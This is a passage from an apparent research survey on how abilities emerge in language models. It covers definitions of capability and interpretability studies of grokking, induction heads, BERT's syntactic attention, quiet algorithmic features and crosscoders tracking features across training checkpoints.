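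The most contested step in the argument is the last one, that until someone thinks of an input that reveals the difference between the two methods, researchers can distinguish them only by evidence from inside the model.

### Predicting answers to new inputs

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied 270 small transformers that classified strings of parentheses. A string was valid if every parenthesis was properly paired, as in "(())". Every invalid string in the training data had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could succeed either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in the training data.

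The researchers then tested the models on strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. Most models clustered around one rule or the other. The researchers could often predict which rule a model would follow by examining its attention heads on familiar strings alone. Some heads distinguished positions where more parentheses had been closed than opened, and models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule.

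Internal evidence can reveal a difference between models that the ordinary test score doesn't show. But anyone who had thought to test the input ")(" could have found the difference more easily from the outputs. Li and colleagues also needed those outputs to confirm their interpretation of the attention patterns. They had hundreds of small models to compare, whereas a developer usually has a few large ones and no list of the rules the models might be following.

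The telltale heads also did not always cause models to follow the rule that their attention patterns predicted. When the researchers forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, models with the most common kind of telltale head became better at rejecting the new strings, so these heads had been interfering with the nesting rule. The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so an ablation that seems harmless on familiar inputs may still change a model's behaviour on new ones.

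Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, had more success with components that do cause the behaviour. One of their five tasks asked whether an item's price lay between two bounds, which requires comparing the price with each bound. They located the activations that carried the results of these comparisons. When the model answered an unfamiliar version of the question, such as one with prices in lira instead of dollars, they copied those activations into its runs on questions it was known to answer correctly. If the copied activations reproduced its answer to the unfamiliar version, the model had probably used its normal method, so they predicted the answer was right.

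On familiar questions, this method distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as the model's confidence did. On unfamiliar questions, it did so better than earlier methods, raising the average score on a standard measure by 13.84%. Researchers must already know how the model solves the task to use the method, so it is better suited to checking how far a known ability extends than to discovering a new one.

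Internal evidence can be as ambiguous as a test score. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data mention male doctors but no female doctors or other men. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el" in Spanish might respond to doctors or to men, and the training data would not show which. Researchers would have to try a sentence about a man who is not a doctor, just as they would test new sums to expose a memorised table. Looking inside the model therefore does not remove the need for new inputs, though it may suggest which ones to try.

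### Capability as what a model can do

The opposing view is based on how people normally talk about abilities. We can find out whether a pianist can play a sonata without scanning their brain. Likewise, on this view, a model's internals may be evidence of a capability, but they are not part of what "capability" means.

Philosophers have defined ability for language models by adapting an old analysis of human ability, which says that people can do something if they would succeed when they tried. On this account, a model can do X if there are background conditions, such as a particular prompt, under which it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the model is directed at X. The definition uses "directed at" instead of "trying" to avoid assuming that the model has intentions.

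A researcher can test whether an output is directed at addition by making small changes to the question. If a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model told to answer 57 to everything would get the original sum right by coincidence, but it would still answer 57 after the 23 was changed to 24. Its correct answer to the original sum would therefore not be evidence that it can add.

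Testing a model on unfamiliar sums would also expose memorised answers. But if the model had memorised every sum it would ever meet, it would still count as able to add in that setting. Krakauer and colleagues could accept that it had this ability and still deny that the ability was emergent.

This account is hard to apply when two explanations fit every output the researcher has collected. The researcher may then have to intervene on the model's internals to decide which is the "best explanation", so the internals can settle whether the model has the capability even though circuits aren't part of the definition.

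Perfect safety training is another difficult case. Even if no prompt could get a model to attempt a harmful task, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Under this account, the model would then still have the ability, though many people would say the training had removed it. One possible fix is to require that the model have a realistic chance of making the attempt.

### One ability or twenty?

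Background conditions also matter because a prompt can explain how to do a task. In-context learning is a model's use of examples or instructions in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Anwar and colleagues describe a model that can add and learns to multiply when the prompt explains how to multiply using addition. It is unclear whether such a prompt brings out an existing ability or creates a new one.

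Sheng Lu and colleagues argued that many supposedly emergent abilities are in-context learning. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, they tested four families of models on 22 tasks, separating the effect of worked examples in the prompt from the effects of step-by-step prompting and of training to follow instructions. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One of these mainly required remembered facts, and the other tested grammar with made-up words. Lu and colleagues concluded that the models had become better at learning from examples, which they could apply to many tasks, and had not acquired a separate reasoning ability for each task.

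If this is right, a long list of new abilities may all result from a single internal change, which could itself be emergent on Krakauer and colleagues' definition. But the conclusion rests on the models' scores, which do not show that the tasks share a mechanism. Examples can also show a model which task to attempt without teaching it how to do it. In that case, a failure without examples would be little evidence of what the model could already do.

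The survey objects that newer models score far higher, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaching 96.4% on GSM8K word problems. The results of Lu and colleagues may therefore not describe later models, but we can't tell from a high score whether a model depends on in-context learning to get it.

Another experiment in the survey supports the link between in-context learning and other abilities. Elhady and colleagues gave Llama 2 further training in Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, with or without some English text mixed in. Both versions ended with almost the same loss in the new language, but their accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points. The version trained without English lost nearly all its in-context learning ability within 2,000 steps, before its accuracy fell behind. However, its weights had also moved much further from their starting values, so it may have lost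 other things the tests required.

### Four cases

The table applies both definitions to four kinds of change. The middle column assumes that researchers have tested the model on suitable inputs.

| What changes | Does the model have a new capability, judged by what it can do? | Is the change emergent, on Krakauer and colleagues' definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and mechanism | Yes | Yes, if the mechanism is coarse-grained |
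| Behaviour only, using old parts | Yes, unless some prompt could already produce it | Unclear |
| Mechanism only | No | No, because performance has not improved |
| Neither, only the score | No | No |

The survey's best example of new behaviour with a new mechanism comes from Yang and colleagues. They gave models sequences that followed a pattern such as ABA or ABB, with different words in place of the letters. In models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, early attention heads converted the words into abstract variables, later heads continued the pattern, and still later heads converted the result back into a word. A decoder identified the variables with over 98% accuracy, even for words it wasn't trained on. Four GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters lacked heads that reliably converted words into variables, and did badly on the task.

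Both definitions count this as something new. The evidence that the heads and the ability arrive together is weaker, because GPT-2 also differs from the newer models in its training data and design. Comparing finished models cannot show whether the heads and the ability developed at the same time.

When a score changes only because the grading was faulty, the change is easy to judge. For example, a program that checks code may reject correct answers because of their formatting, so a small change in format can look like a new ability. The jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues produced with exact-match scoring are less clear-cut. If people say a model "can" do a task only once it gets 50% of whole answers right, steady progress will eventually take it past that mark without any internal reorganisation. The choice of mark is a decision about how to use the word "can", and it doesn't affect the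 model's error rate on each part of the answer, which can be measured.

Li and colleagues found something close to a new mechanism without new behaviour. During training, some of their one-layer models kept at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings while their answers to the new strings changed. For a time, these models seemed to classify new strings by their first symbol alone, a rule that would have failed on many familiar strings. The researchers suspect the cause was a leftover circuit that the models suppressed on familiar data. But the change affected some outputs, so a wider test would put this case in the first row of the table.

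A circuit that affected no output would fail both definitions, because Krakauer and colleagues require successful performance as well as new representations. But it would count as a capability under Anwar and colleagues' internal definition, which requires only that some part of the network can do the task. Whether to call a dormant circuit a capability is again a matter of words. For safety, it matters more whether an unusual prompt or a little fine-tuning would activate the circuit, which is a factual question.

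The two definitions are most likely to give different answers when a model produces new behaviour using mechanisms it already had. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, may be an example. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) divides the difference between a reasoning model and its base model into two components. One is a set of directions in the base model's activations, each of which produces a particular reasoning behaviour. The other is a classifier, taken from the reasoning model, that selects when to use each direction. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has. Training on another model's written reasoning, by contrast, changes the mechanisms themselves.

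Krakauer and colleagues' definition doesn't clearly settle whether this is emergence. The representations already existed, which counts against it, but using them for new tasks resembles the definition's fifth condition, generalisation. Judging by behaviour also depends on a convention about what counts as the same model. Changing the prompt leaves the model the same and fine-tuning produces a different one, but activating a direction inside the base model isn't clearly either case.

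The facts are also in dispute. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) compared base and reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and described each model's activations as switching between a few hidden states. The reasoning models had more distinct patterns of switching, and transferring these dynamics to base models improved their performance on hard problems. The paper concludes that training had reorganised the models globally.

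These findings may be compatible, because learning when to use old mechanisms could change how a model switches between states. Disabling the base model's reasoning directions inside the trained model would be a more direct test. If training had only taught the model when to use them, the corresponding behaviours should disappear.

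## What happens inside a model when a simple ability forms?

Researchers have followed a few simple abilities, and the mechanisms behind them, through training instead of comparing finished models. The best-studied cases are modular addition, continuing repeated text, English grammar and a set of textbook algorithms.

### Grokking: a circuit behind memorised answers

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a limit, as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose quickly to nearly 100%, a delayed generalisation known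 as grokking.

The researchers found that the model had learned to add by rotation. The idea is easier to follow with seven numbers than with 113. The numbers 0 to 6 sit evenly around a circle, 51.4° apart. Adding 3 and 5 means starting at 0 and turning by 154.3°, then by 257.1°. The total, 411.4°, is a full turn plus 51.4°, which ends at 1. This is correct because 3 + 5 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

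The network does this with sines and cosines, in three steps.

1. The first layer of weights turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights give every candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

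The model repeats this at several frequencies and adds up the scores. The table shows why, using 3 + 5 modulo 7.

| Candidate answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The correct answer leads by 0.38 with one frequency and by 1.60 with two, because wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. With 113 numbers, the lead at a single frequency would be only about 0.0015. The model in the main experiment used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar solution in two-layer networks as a majority vote among frequencies.

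Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the model. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The MLP passes the sines and cosines through ten directions in its activations, two for each frequency. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. The researchers also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change. In Krakauer and colleagues' terms, the five frequencies come close to screening off the individual neurons.

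### Two measures of hidden progress

Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each checkpoint. They used two progress measures, quantities that track a mechanism as it forms.

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after removing everything from the output scores except a constant and the terms for the five key frequencies. It falls as the rotation circuit becomes able to solve the task alone.
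- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so removing five hardly affects them. The excluded loss therefore rises as the model comes to rely on the circuit.

Together with the ordinary losses, these measures divide training into three phases. Each step in the table is one pass through the training data.

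| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | High | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For about 8,000 training steps, the model was switching from memorised answers to a general method, while its performance on both familiar and unseen sums hardly changed. This is a clear example of a new mechanism forming without a new ability. The circuit for the general method could not yet produce good answers to unseen sums because the remaining memorisation still interfered.

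Weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training, seems to drive the change. The rotation circuit fits the training data with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the models never generalised. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* also describes three stages of grokking, in which weight decay prunes the frequencies that the final solution does not use.

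Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking results from the gradual growth of a circuit followed by the removal of memorised answers, not from a sudden shift. Their measures support gradual growth, but the removal looks more abrupt. The restricted loss bends around when test performance begins to improve, and the weights concentrate on a few frequencies much faster during the removal than before it.

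The long delay also depends on the training data. With enough examples, training and test loss dropped sharply together. Memorised answers are unusually likely to hide a general method when a model sees a small dataset thousands of times, so the 8,000-step lead may be a poor guide to models that see most of their training text only a few times.

Both progress measures use the model's output scores, not its activations, so in principle someone could have calculated them without looking inside the model. But the researchers knew to single out these five frequencies, among the thousands of components in the scores, only because they had studied the model's internals.

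### Induction heads: continuing a repeated sequence

The best-known circuit in language models continues patterns that appeared earlier in the text. Given "A B C A B", it predicts C, using two attention heads in different layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied how this circuit forms in 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters.

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of C now also carries the information "preceded by B".
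2. At the second B, the induction head in a later layer attends to positions that carry "preceded by B". It finds C and raises the probability that C comes next.

This works for any A, B and C, including random tokens that never appeared together in training, so it is a general rule rather than a table of common phrases. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by testing for this behaviour on repeated random sequences.

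They measured the corresponding ability with the in-context learning score, which is the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th:

score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra text. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it grew to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start. The final score was nearly the same for models of very different sizes, except that one-layer models never gained much.

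Induction heads formed in the same window. The aggregate loss had a small bump there, where it briefly fell more steeply than before or after. The improvement is visible even in the average because repetition is so common in ordinary text.

The bump still hid some predictions that got worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

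### Testing whether the heads cause the ability

Induction heads and better predictions late in a text may appear together because they have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest, for example, that the models might have learned in this window to combine the outputs of different layers. That would make induction heads possible, and perhaps also other mechanisms that improve these predictions.

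To test the connection, they changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one. In their "smeared key" models, each key was a mixture of the usual key and the one before it:

new key at position j = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

The model learned a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head. The new keys contain information about the previous token, so they replace the previous-token head, and a single layer is enough for induction.

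With this change, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning they otherwise lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Barez and colleagues point out that this is evidence about how the ability develops, whereas ablating a component in a finished model shows only that the model now depends on it. The one-layer result also counts against the idea that a general ability to combine attention layers was responsible, because these models had only one.

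Ablations of small models gave further support. Removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning in models made only of attention heads. The effect was harder to interpret in models that also had MLPs, because the two kinds of component can work together. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their largest models and had only 15 checkpoints for them. They therefore say they have correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

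Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model also did more than copy. One attended to the matching words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Given made-up categories, such as a month followed by an animal, another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. The researchers found these behaviours in a fully trained model, so it's unclear whether the behaviours developed along with literal copying or much later.

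Unlike the rotation circuit, induction heads were not a clear advance sign of the new ability. They appeared in the same window as the ability, and anyone tracking the in-context learning score would have noticed the change from outputs alone. The internal evidence was useful for explaining the change and finding a way to shift its timing.

### Why the circuit forms suddenly

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, examined the sudden change more closely in a two-layer transformer. Each sequence contained two labelled handwritten characters, then a third character of the same type as one of the first two. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model could label the third character only by finding the matching one and copying its label.

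Accuracy first settled at 50%, because the model had learned to choose one of the two labels it was shown but not which one was correct. It then jumped to 99.99% as several induction heads formed. The strongest head was enough for 98% accuracy without the other heads in its layer. Removing only that head also left accuracy at about 98%, because the weaker heads together made up for it. Removing any one of the others had almost no effect. The heads' contributions add up, so removing one head at a time would make most of them look useless.

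This redundancy does not explain the jump, because models trained with only one active head in the second layer still improved suddenly, though later than models with all the heads. To find the cause, Singh and colleagues developed a technique called clamping, in which they fixed one part of the computation in its finished form from the start of training and let the model learn the rest.

Clamping divided the circuit into three parts: the previous-token step in the first layer, a step that matches the current character to an earlier one, and a step that copies the label to the output. The sudden change took about 200,000 training steps with nothing clamped, and about 75,000 with the first layer already working. When copying was the only part left to learn, the loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off, with no sudden change. The curve was similarly smooth when only the matching step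 was left to learn.

Performance depends on a product of parts, as in the simpler networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, so improving one part does little until the others are strong. Performance can therefore change sharply even if each part would improve smoothly with the others already in place. In normal training the others start out weak, so each part may also improve slowly at first and then speed up.

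Dividing the circuit into parts also helped explain the timing of the change. Training on more types of character delayed only matching, and using more labels delayed only copying. Either delay held back the whole circuit, so measuring only the complete induction head would have shown both delays but not their different causes.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) took this analysis further using a simplified transformer. They proved that training on a minimal task keeps the weights within a space of only 19 dimensions, and found that three of these account for the emergence of the induction head. The time until it emerges grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. Results this exact depend on the simplified model and task.

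### Grammar in BERT: structure before ability

Both circuits handle abstract patterns. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied a more familiar ability, the use of English grammar. They trained BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, and saved checkpoints up to step 300,000.

Some attention heads in BERT specialise in grammatical relations. In "she wrote a long letter", for example, one head might link "long" to "letter" and another might link "letter" to "wrote". Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by choosing the best head for each type of relation and counting how often its strongest attention linked the right pair of words. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs. A model passes an item if it gives a higher likelihood score to a sentence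 such as "These patients do respect themselves" than to the same sentence ending in "himself".

In all three training runs, the attention structure appeared suddenly, at a point the researchers call the structure onset. It then levelled off, and the BLiMP grammar score rose sharply soon afterwards. The aggregate loss dropped steeply across both events, roughly between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Both the structure and the grammar score still changed abruptly when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with graded measures, so Schaeffer and colleagues' objection does not apply.

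The order alone does not show that one caused the other. In fact, among 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, those with more attention structure were no better at grammar. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training. They added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between related words)

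A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three runs of each kind. Guessing would score 50% on grammar.

| Training | Prediction loss, step 100,000 | Grammar score | Prediction loss, step 300,000 | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
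| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training made the models worse at grammar and prevented the sudden rise in the BLiMP score. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. The scores support the weaker claim that it helps, since at step 300,000 the suppressed models still had about half of the normal models' advantage over guessing. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because there were only three runs of each kind and the standard errors were five percentage points.

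The penalty may also have done other damage, because it discouraged attention to the words that often help most in predicting a hidden word. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have changed something closely related to the structure they measured. However, when they shifted the onset of the structure to other times, the rise in grammar scores still followed it, which supports their account.

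Promoting the structure did not clearly improve grammar and made prediction much worse. This suggests that a model needs some of the structure but gains little from having more of it. If all 25 finished models already had enough, that could also explain why they showed no correlation.

### One drop or several

The suppressed models also learned something else sooner, as their loss began to fall quickly at about step 6,000, well before the structure appeared in normal training. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models relied more on words far from the hidden one and less on local grammar. This competing strategy may be why brief suppression helped. Models that could not form the structure for the first 3,000 steps were slightly ahead at step 100,000, but they had lost this advantage by step 300,000. After much longer suppression, the structure no longer appeared suddenly, even when the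 researchers removed the penalty.

To see what was improving during these drops, the researchers tested the models on short pieces of text, or n-grams. They hid one word in each piece and measured how much probability the model gave the hidden word. In normal training, predictions for pieces of every length improved suddenly at the structure onset. In the suppressed models, the improvements came one after another, starting with the longest pieces, and the aggregate loss looked smooth.

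This resembles the earlier calculation with ten skills, where the loss dropped sharply when the gains were simultaneous and gradually when they were staggered. Chen and colleagues see it as possible support for Nanda and Lieberum's conjecture that smooth loss curves hide many abrupt gains. But the gains in normal training may only seem simultaneous. They came later, when checkpoints were further apart, so gains in quick succession would have looked simultaneous.

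### Quiet features: progress while the loss is flat

In BERT, grammatical structure began to form when the loss began to fall. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for internal progress while the loss was barely moving. They trained transformers on ten problems with known solutions, including binary addition, binary multiplication, finding the shortest path through a network, and choosing the largest set of activities that do not overlap.

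As training computation increased, the best achievable loss on six of the ten tasks first stayed flat or fell slowly, then dropped quickly. The same pattern appeared within single training runs. No model saw a training example twice, so, unlike in grokking, the delay could not come from memorised answers hiding a general method. The pattern did depend on difficulty. On one task, finding the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, the two phases appeared with longer sequences but not with sequences of eight numbers.

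The researchers then used linear probes to look for the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would compute. One example is the carry when adding numbers. Another is the queue of points waiting to be visited in breadth-first search, which explores a network outwards from a starting point. The researchers trained each probe on 10,000 examples that the model had not seen. They compared it with a probe on an untrained copy of the model, because probes can read some information even from a model with random weights.

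In the four tasks for which Naidu and colleagues plot probe results, probes could detect some features before the loss dropped. They call these "quiet" features, and those that appeared only during or after the drop "loud" features. In the addition task, carries at early positions in the answer appeared first, while in breadth-first search, features at later positions appeared first. Features did not always appear in the order of the algorithm's steps, and some appeared at about the same time as others that depend on them.

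Binary addition shows how a model can learn something useful without lowering its loss. Each bit of the answer depends on three bits, one from each input number and the carry, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A model that has only the carry, or any two of the three bits, can predict the answer bit no better than chance. The loss improves only when all three are available in the same place. Since training responds only to the loss, computing the carry must presumably reduce it slightly before then, perhaps by too little to see on the plots.

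### What the ablations found

To test whether the models use these features, Naidu and colleagues also removed some of them. At each position, they made the smallest change to the activations that left the probe unable to favour either answer. If the probe computes w·x + b from activations x, the change is

x* = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) w

As a control, they removed a random direction instead. The table gives most of the results.

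| Task | Feature removed | Loss with no ablation | Loss without the feature | Loss without a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of first number | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of first number | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
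| Multiplication, 16 bits | Next bit of first number | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |

Removing the carry raised the loss in both addition and multiplication. Removing the next bit of the first number had no effect on 16-bit addition or multiplication, even though a probe could read that bit. In 32-bit addition, removing it made the model slightly worse than guessing each bit. The 16-bit models may also have stored the information in a second direction, or recovered it from the input in a later layer. Probes alone would have made all these features look equally important.

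Most of the models in the table had almost no errors before the ablation, so their loss had already dropped. The ablations therefore show that finished models use these features, but not that the features had any effect while the loss was flat. A stronger test would be to prevent a feature from forming early and check whether the loss drops later or not at all, as Chen and colleagues did with attention structure.

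Probes also read many quiet features less accurately in models trained with the most computation than in models trained with somewhat less, although the former performed better. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the best models may represent the same information differently, but they did not investigate this. If so, a researcher who tracked only the original feature might think that the model was losing an ability while its performance was improving.

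### The order of events

The table compares the timing in the four cases.

| Case | What happened first | What followed | What the aggregate loss looked like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | The rotation circuit grew for about 8,000 steps | Accuracy on unseen sums jumped | Training loss was flat while the circuit grew |
| Induction heads | Heads and in-context learning appeared in the same window | Both remained | A small bump |
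| Grammar in BERT | Attention structure appeared suddenly | Grammar scores rose sharply | A steep drop across both events |
| Textbook algorithms | Probes could read some features | Loss dropped, and some of the features later faded | Flat or slowly falling, then a steep drop |

In three cases, an internal change came before the ability. Memorised answers hid the rotation circuit, and the carry was of little use until other parts of the calculation were ready. In BERT, the reason for the short delay between the internal structure and the grammatical ability is unknown. Induction heads may have had no such delay, or one too short for the available checkpoints to show.

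Looking inside a model does not always reveal gradual change behind a sudden gain in ability. The rotation circuit grew steadily, but BERT's attention structure appeared as abruptly as its grammatical ability. In the induction circuit, Singh and colleagues found smooth curves only after they divided the computation into the right parts and studied some while holding the others fixed.

### What made these cases tractable

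Most of these tasks were narrow enough for researchers to define success exactly. Nanda and colleagues could even test their model on every possible input. Grammar is broader, but linguists had already labelled the relations between words and written the test sentences.

Knowing what a correct method might look like also helped the researchers. Naidu and colleagues took their list of features from standard algorithms. Nanda and colleagues did not expect addition by rotation, but once they noticed repeating waves in the weights, known trigonometric identities explained the rest. Even other kinds of modular arithmetic are harder to explain. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some have no known formula of this kind. It proposes two measures based on frequencies, and finds that one works well for addition and the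 other for multiplication.

Researchers can save many checkpoints of a small model and repeat its training with one thing changed. The evidence is weakest where this was impractical. The induction-head study had only 15 checkpoints of its largest models, and the checkpoints late in BERT's training were widely spaced.

Even under these conditions, the work on modular addition took a lot of manual effort, and Nanda and colleagues learned which five frequencies mattered only by analysing the finished model. They also could not predict from the restricted and excluded losses when accuracy on unseen sums would jump.

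## Can the formation of abilities be tracked inside language models?

Nanda and colleagues worked out in detail the mechanism a model uses for modular addition, but nobody has a similar account for most of what language models learn. Researchers have therefore tried to track thousands of features at once, or to reduce a model's internal state to a single number and watch for changes in it.

### The correspondence problem

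A feature found at one checkpoint doesn't automatically correspond to a feature at another. Suppose a layer has only two neurons. An early checkpoint might mark plural nouns by activating the first neuron, and a later one by activating the second. A probe trained on the early checkpoint would read the first neuron, so it would not detect the same information at the later one. According to Barez and colleagues, probes and sparse autoencoders perform worse on checkpoints other than the one they were trained on.

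Training a new autoencoder at each checkpoint creates another difficulty, because two autoencoders can find different features in the same activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites an experiment by Paulo and Belrose in which a second autoencoder, trained on the same model and data, recovered only about 30% of the first one's features. If a feature is missing from a later checkpoint's autoencoder, the model may have lost it, or the autoencoder may have divided up the activations differently.

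### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids this matching step by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. Every checkpoint processes the same text, and the crosscoder combines their activations into a single list of feature activities, z. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from that list, using a separate rebuilding step D_c for each checkpoint c. In its simplest form, training minimises

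Σ_c ‖h_c − D_c(z)‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i z_i ‖d_ci‖

Here h_c stands for the activations at checkpoint c, and d_ci is the direction that feature i contributes there. Because the checkpoints share z, a feature keeps its identity even if its direction changes.

The length of the direction, ‖d_ci‖, is called the decoder norm. The second term charges for it, so if a feature does not help to rebuild an early checkpoint, training shrinks its direction there to almost nothing. The decoder norm therefore indicates how strongly a feature is present at each checkpoint. To compare two checkpoints, researchers use the relative decoder norm:

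‖d_2i‖ / (‖d_1i‖ + ‖d_2i‖)

A value near 0 means the feature is present mainly at the first checkpoint, 0.5 means it is equally strong at both, and 1 means it is present only at the second. For example, norms of 0.2 at the first checkpoint and 0.6 at the second give a relative norm of 0.75.

### When features form

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They found two main groups of features. Some already existed in the randomly initialised model, mostly responded to single tokens, and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. At about the same point, the directions of nearly all features rotated by almost 90 degrees, so a probe trained before then would have been useless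 afterwards.

Some features formed abruptly and others gradually. Most then lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so these features must have persisted through most of the remaining training.

The loss fell most steeply before most of these features formed. During that early period, the models were mainly learning how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur, and the loss came close to the lowest value that these frequencies allow. The aggregate loss can therefore drop a lot while few features form, and much of the later formation happens while the loss is falling more slowly.

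More complex features tended to form later, but the relationship was weak. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features, and its ratings correlated at 0.31 with when each feature peaked, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Timing differed more clearly between known types of features. Features that respond to the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while most induction features, which respond to repeated text, arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

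The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied formed much earlier, at the equivalent of about steps 1,250 to 2,500 in Pythia. The models differ, and a head that copies any repeated text may form long before features that handle particular kinds of repetition. Some of the delay could also come from the crosscoder, which can represent one lasting concept as a series of new features.

### Whether the model uses the features

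A strong feature need not affect the output, so Ge and colleagues also ran ablations on the smaller model. They estimated how much each of 98,304 features contributed to three tasks: subject–verb agreement, continuing repeated text, and identifying who received an object. In the third task, a sentence named two people and had one of them hand over an object, and the model had to supply the other's name. Removing a few dozen of the top-ranked features seriously harmed performance on all three tasks at checkpoints throughout training. Keeping only the top-ranked features restored performance on the first two tasks but not on the third, which probably needs many features that the ranking missed.

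For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the end of the phrase "near the desk". The features that contributed most changed during training. These ablations do not show that the ability arose because a feature formed, since the researchers did not intervene in training.

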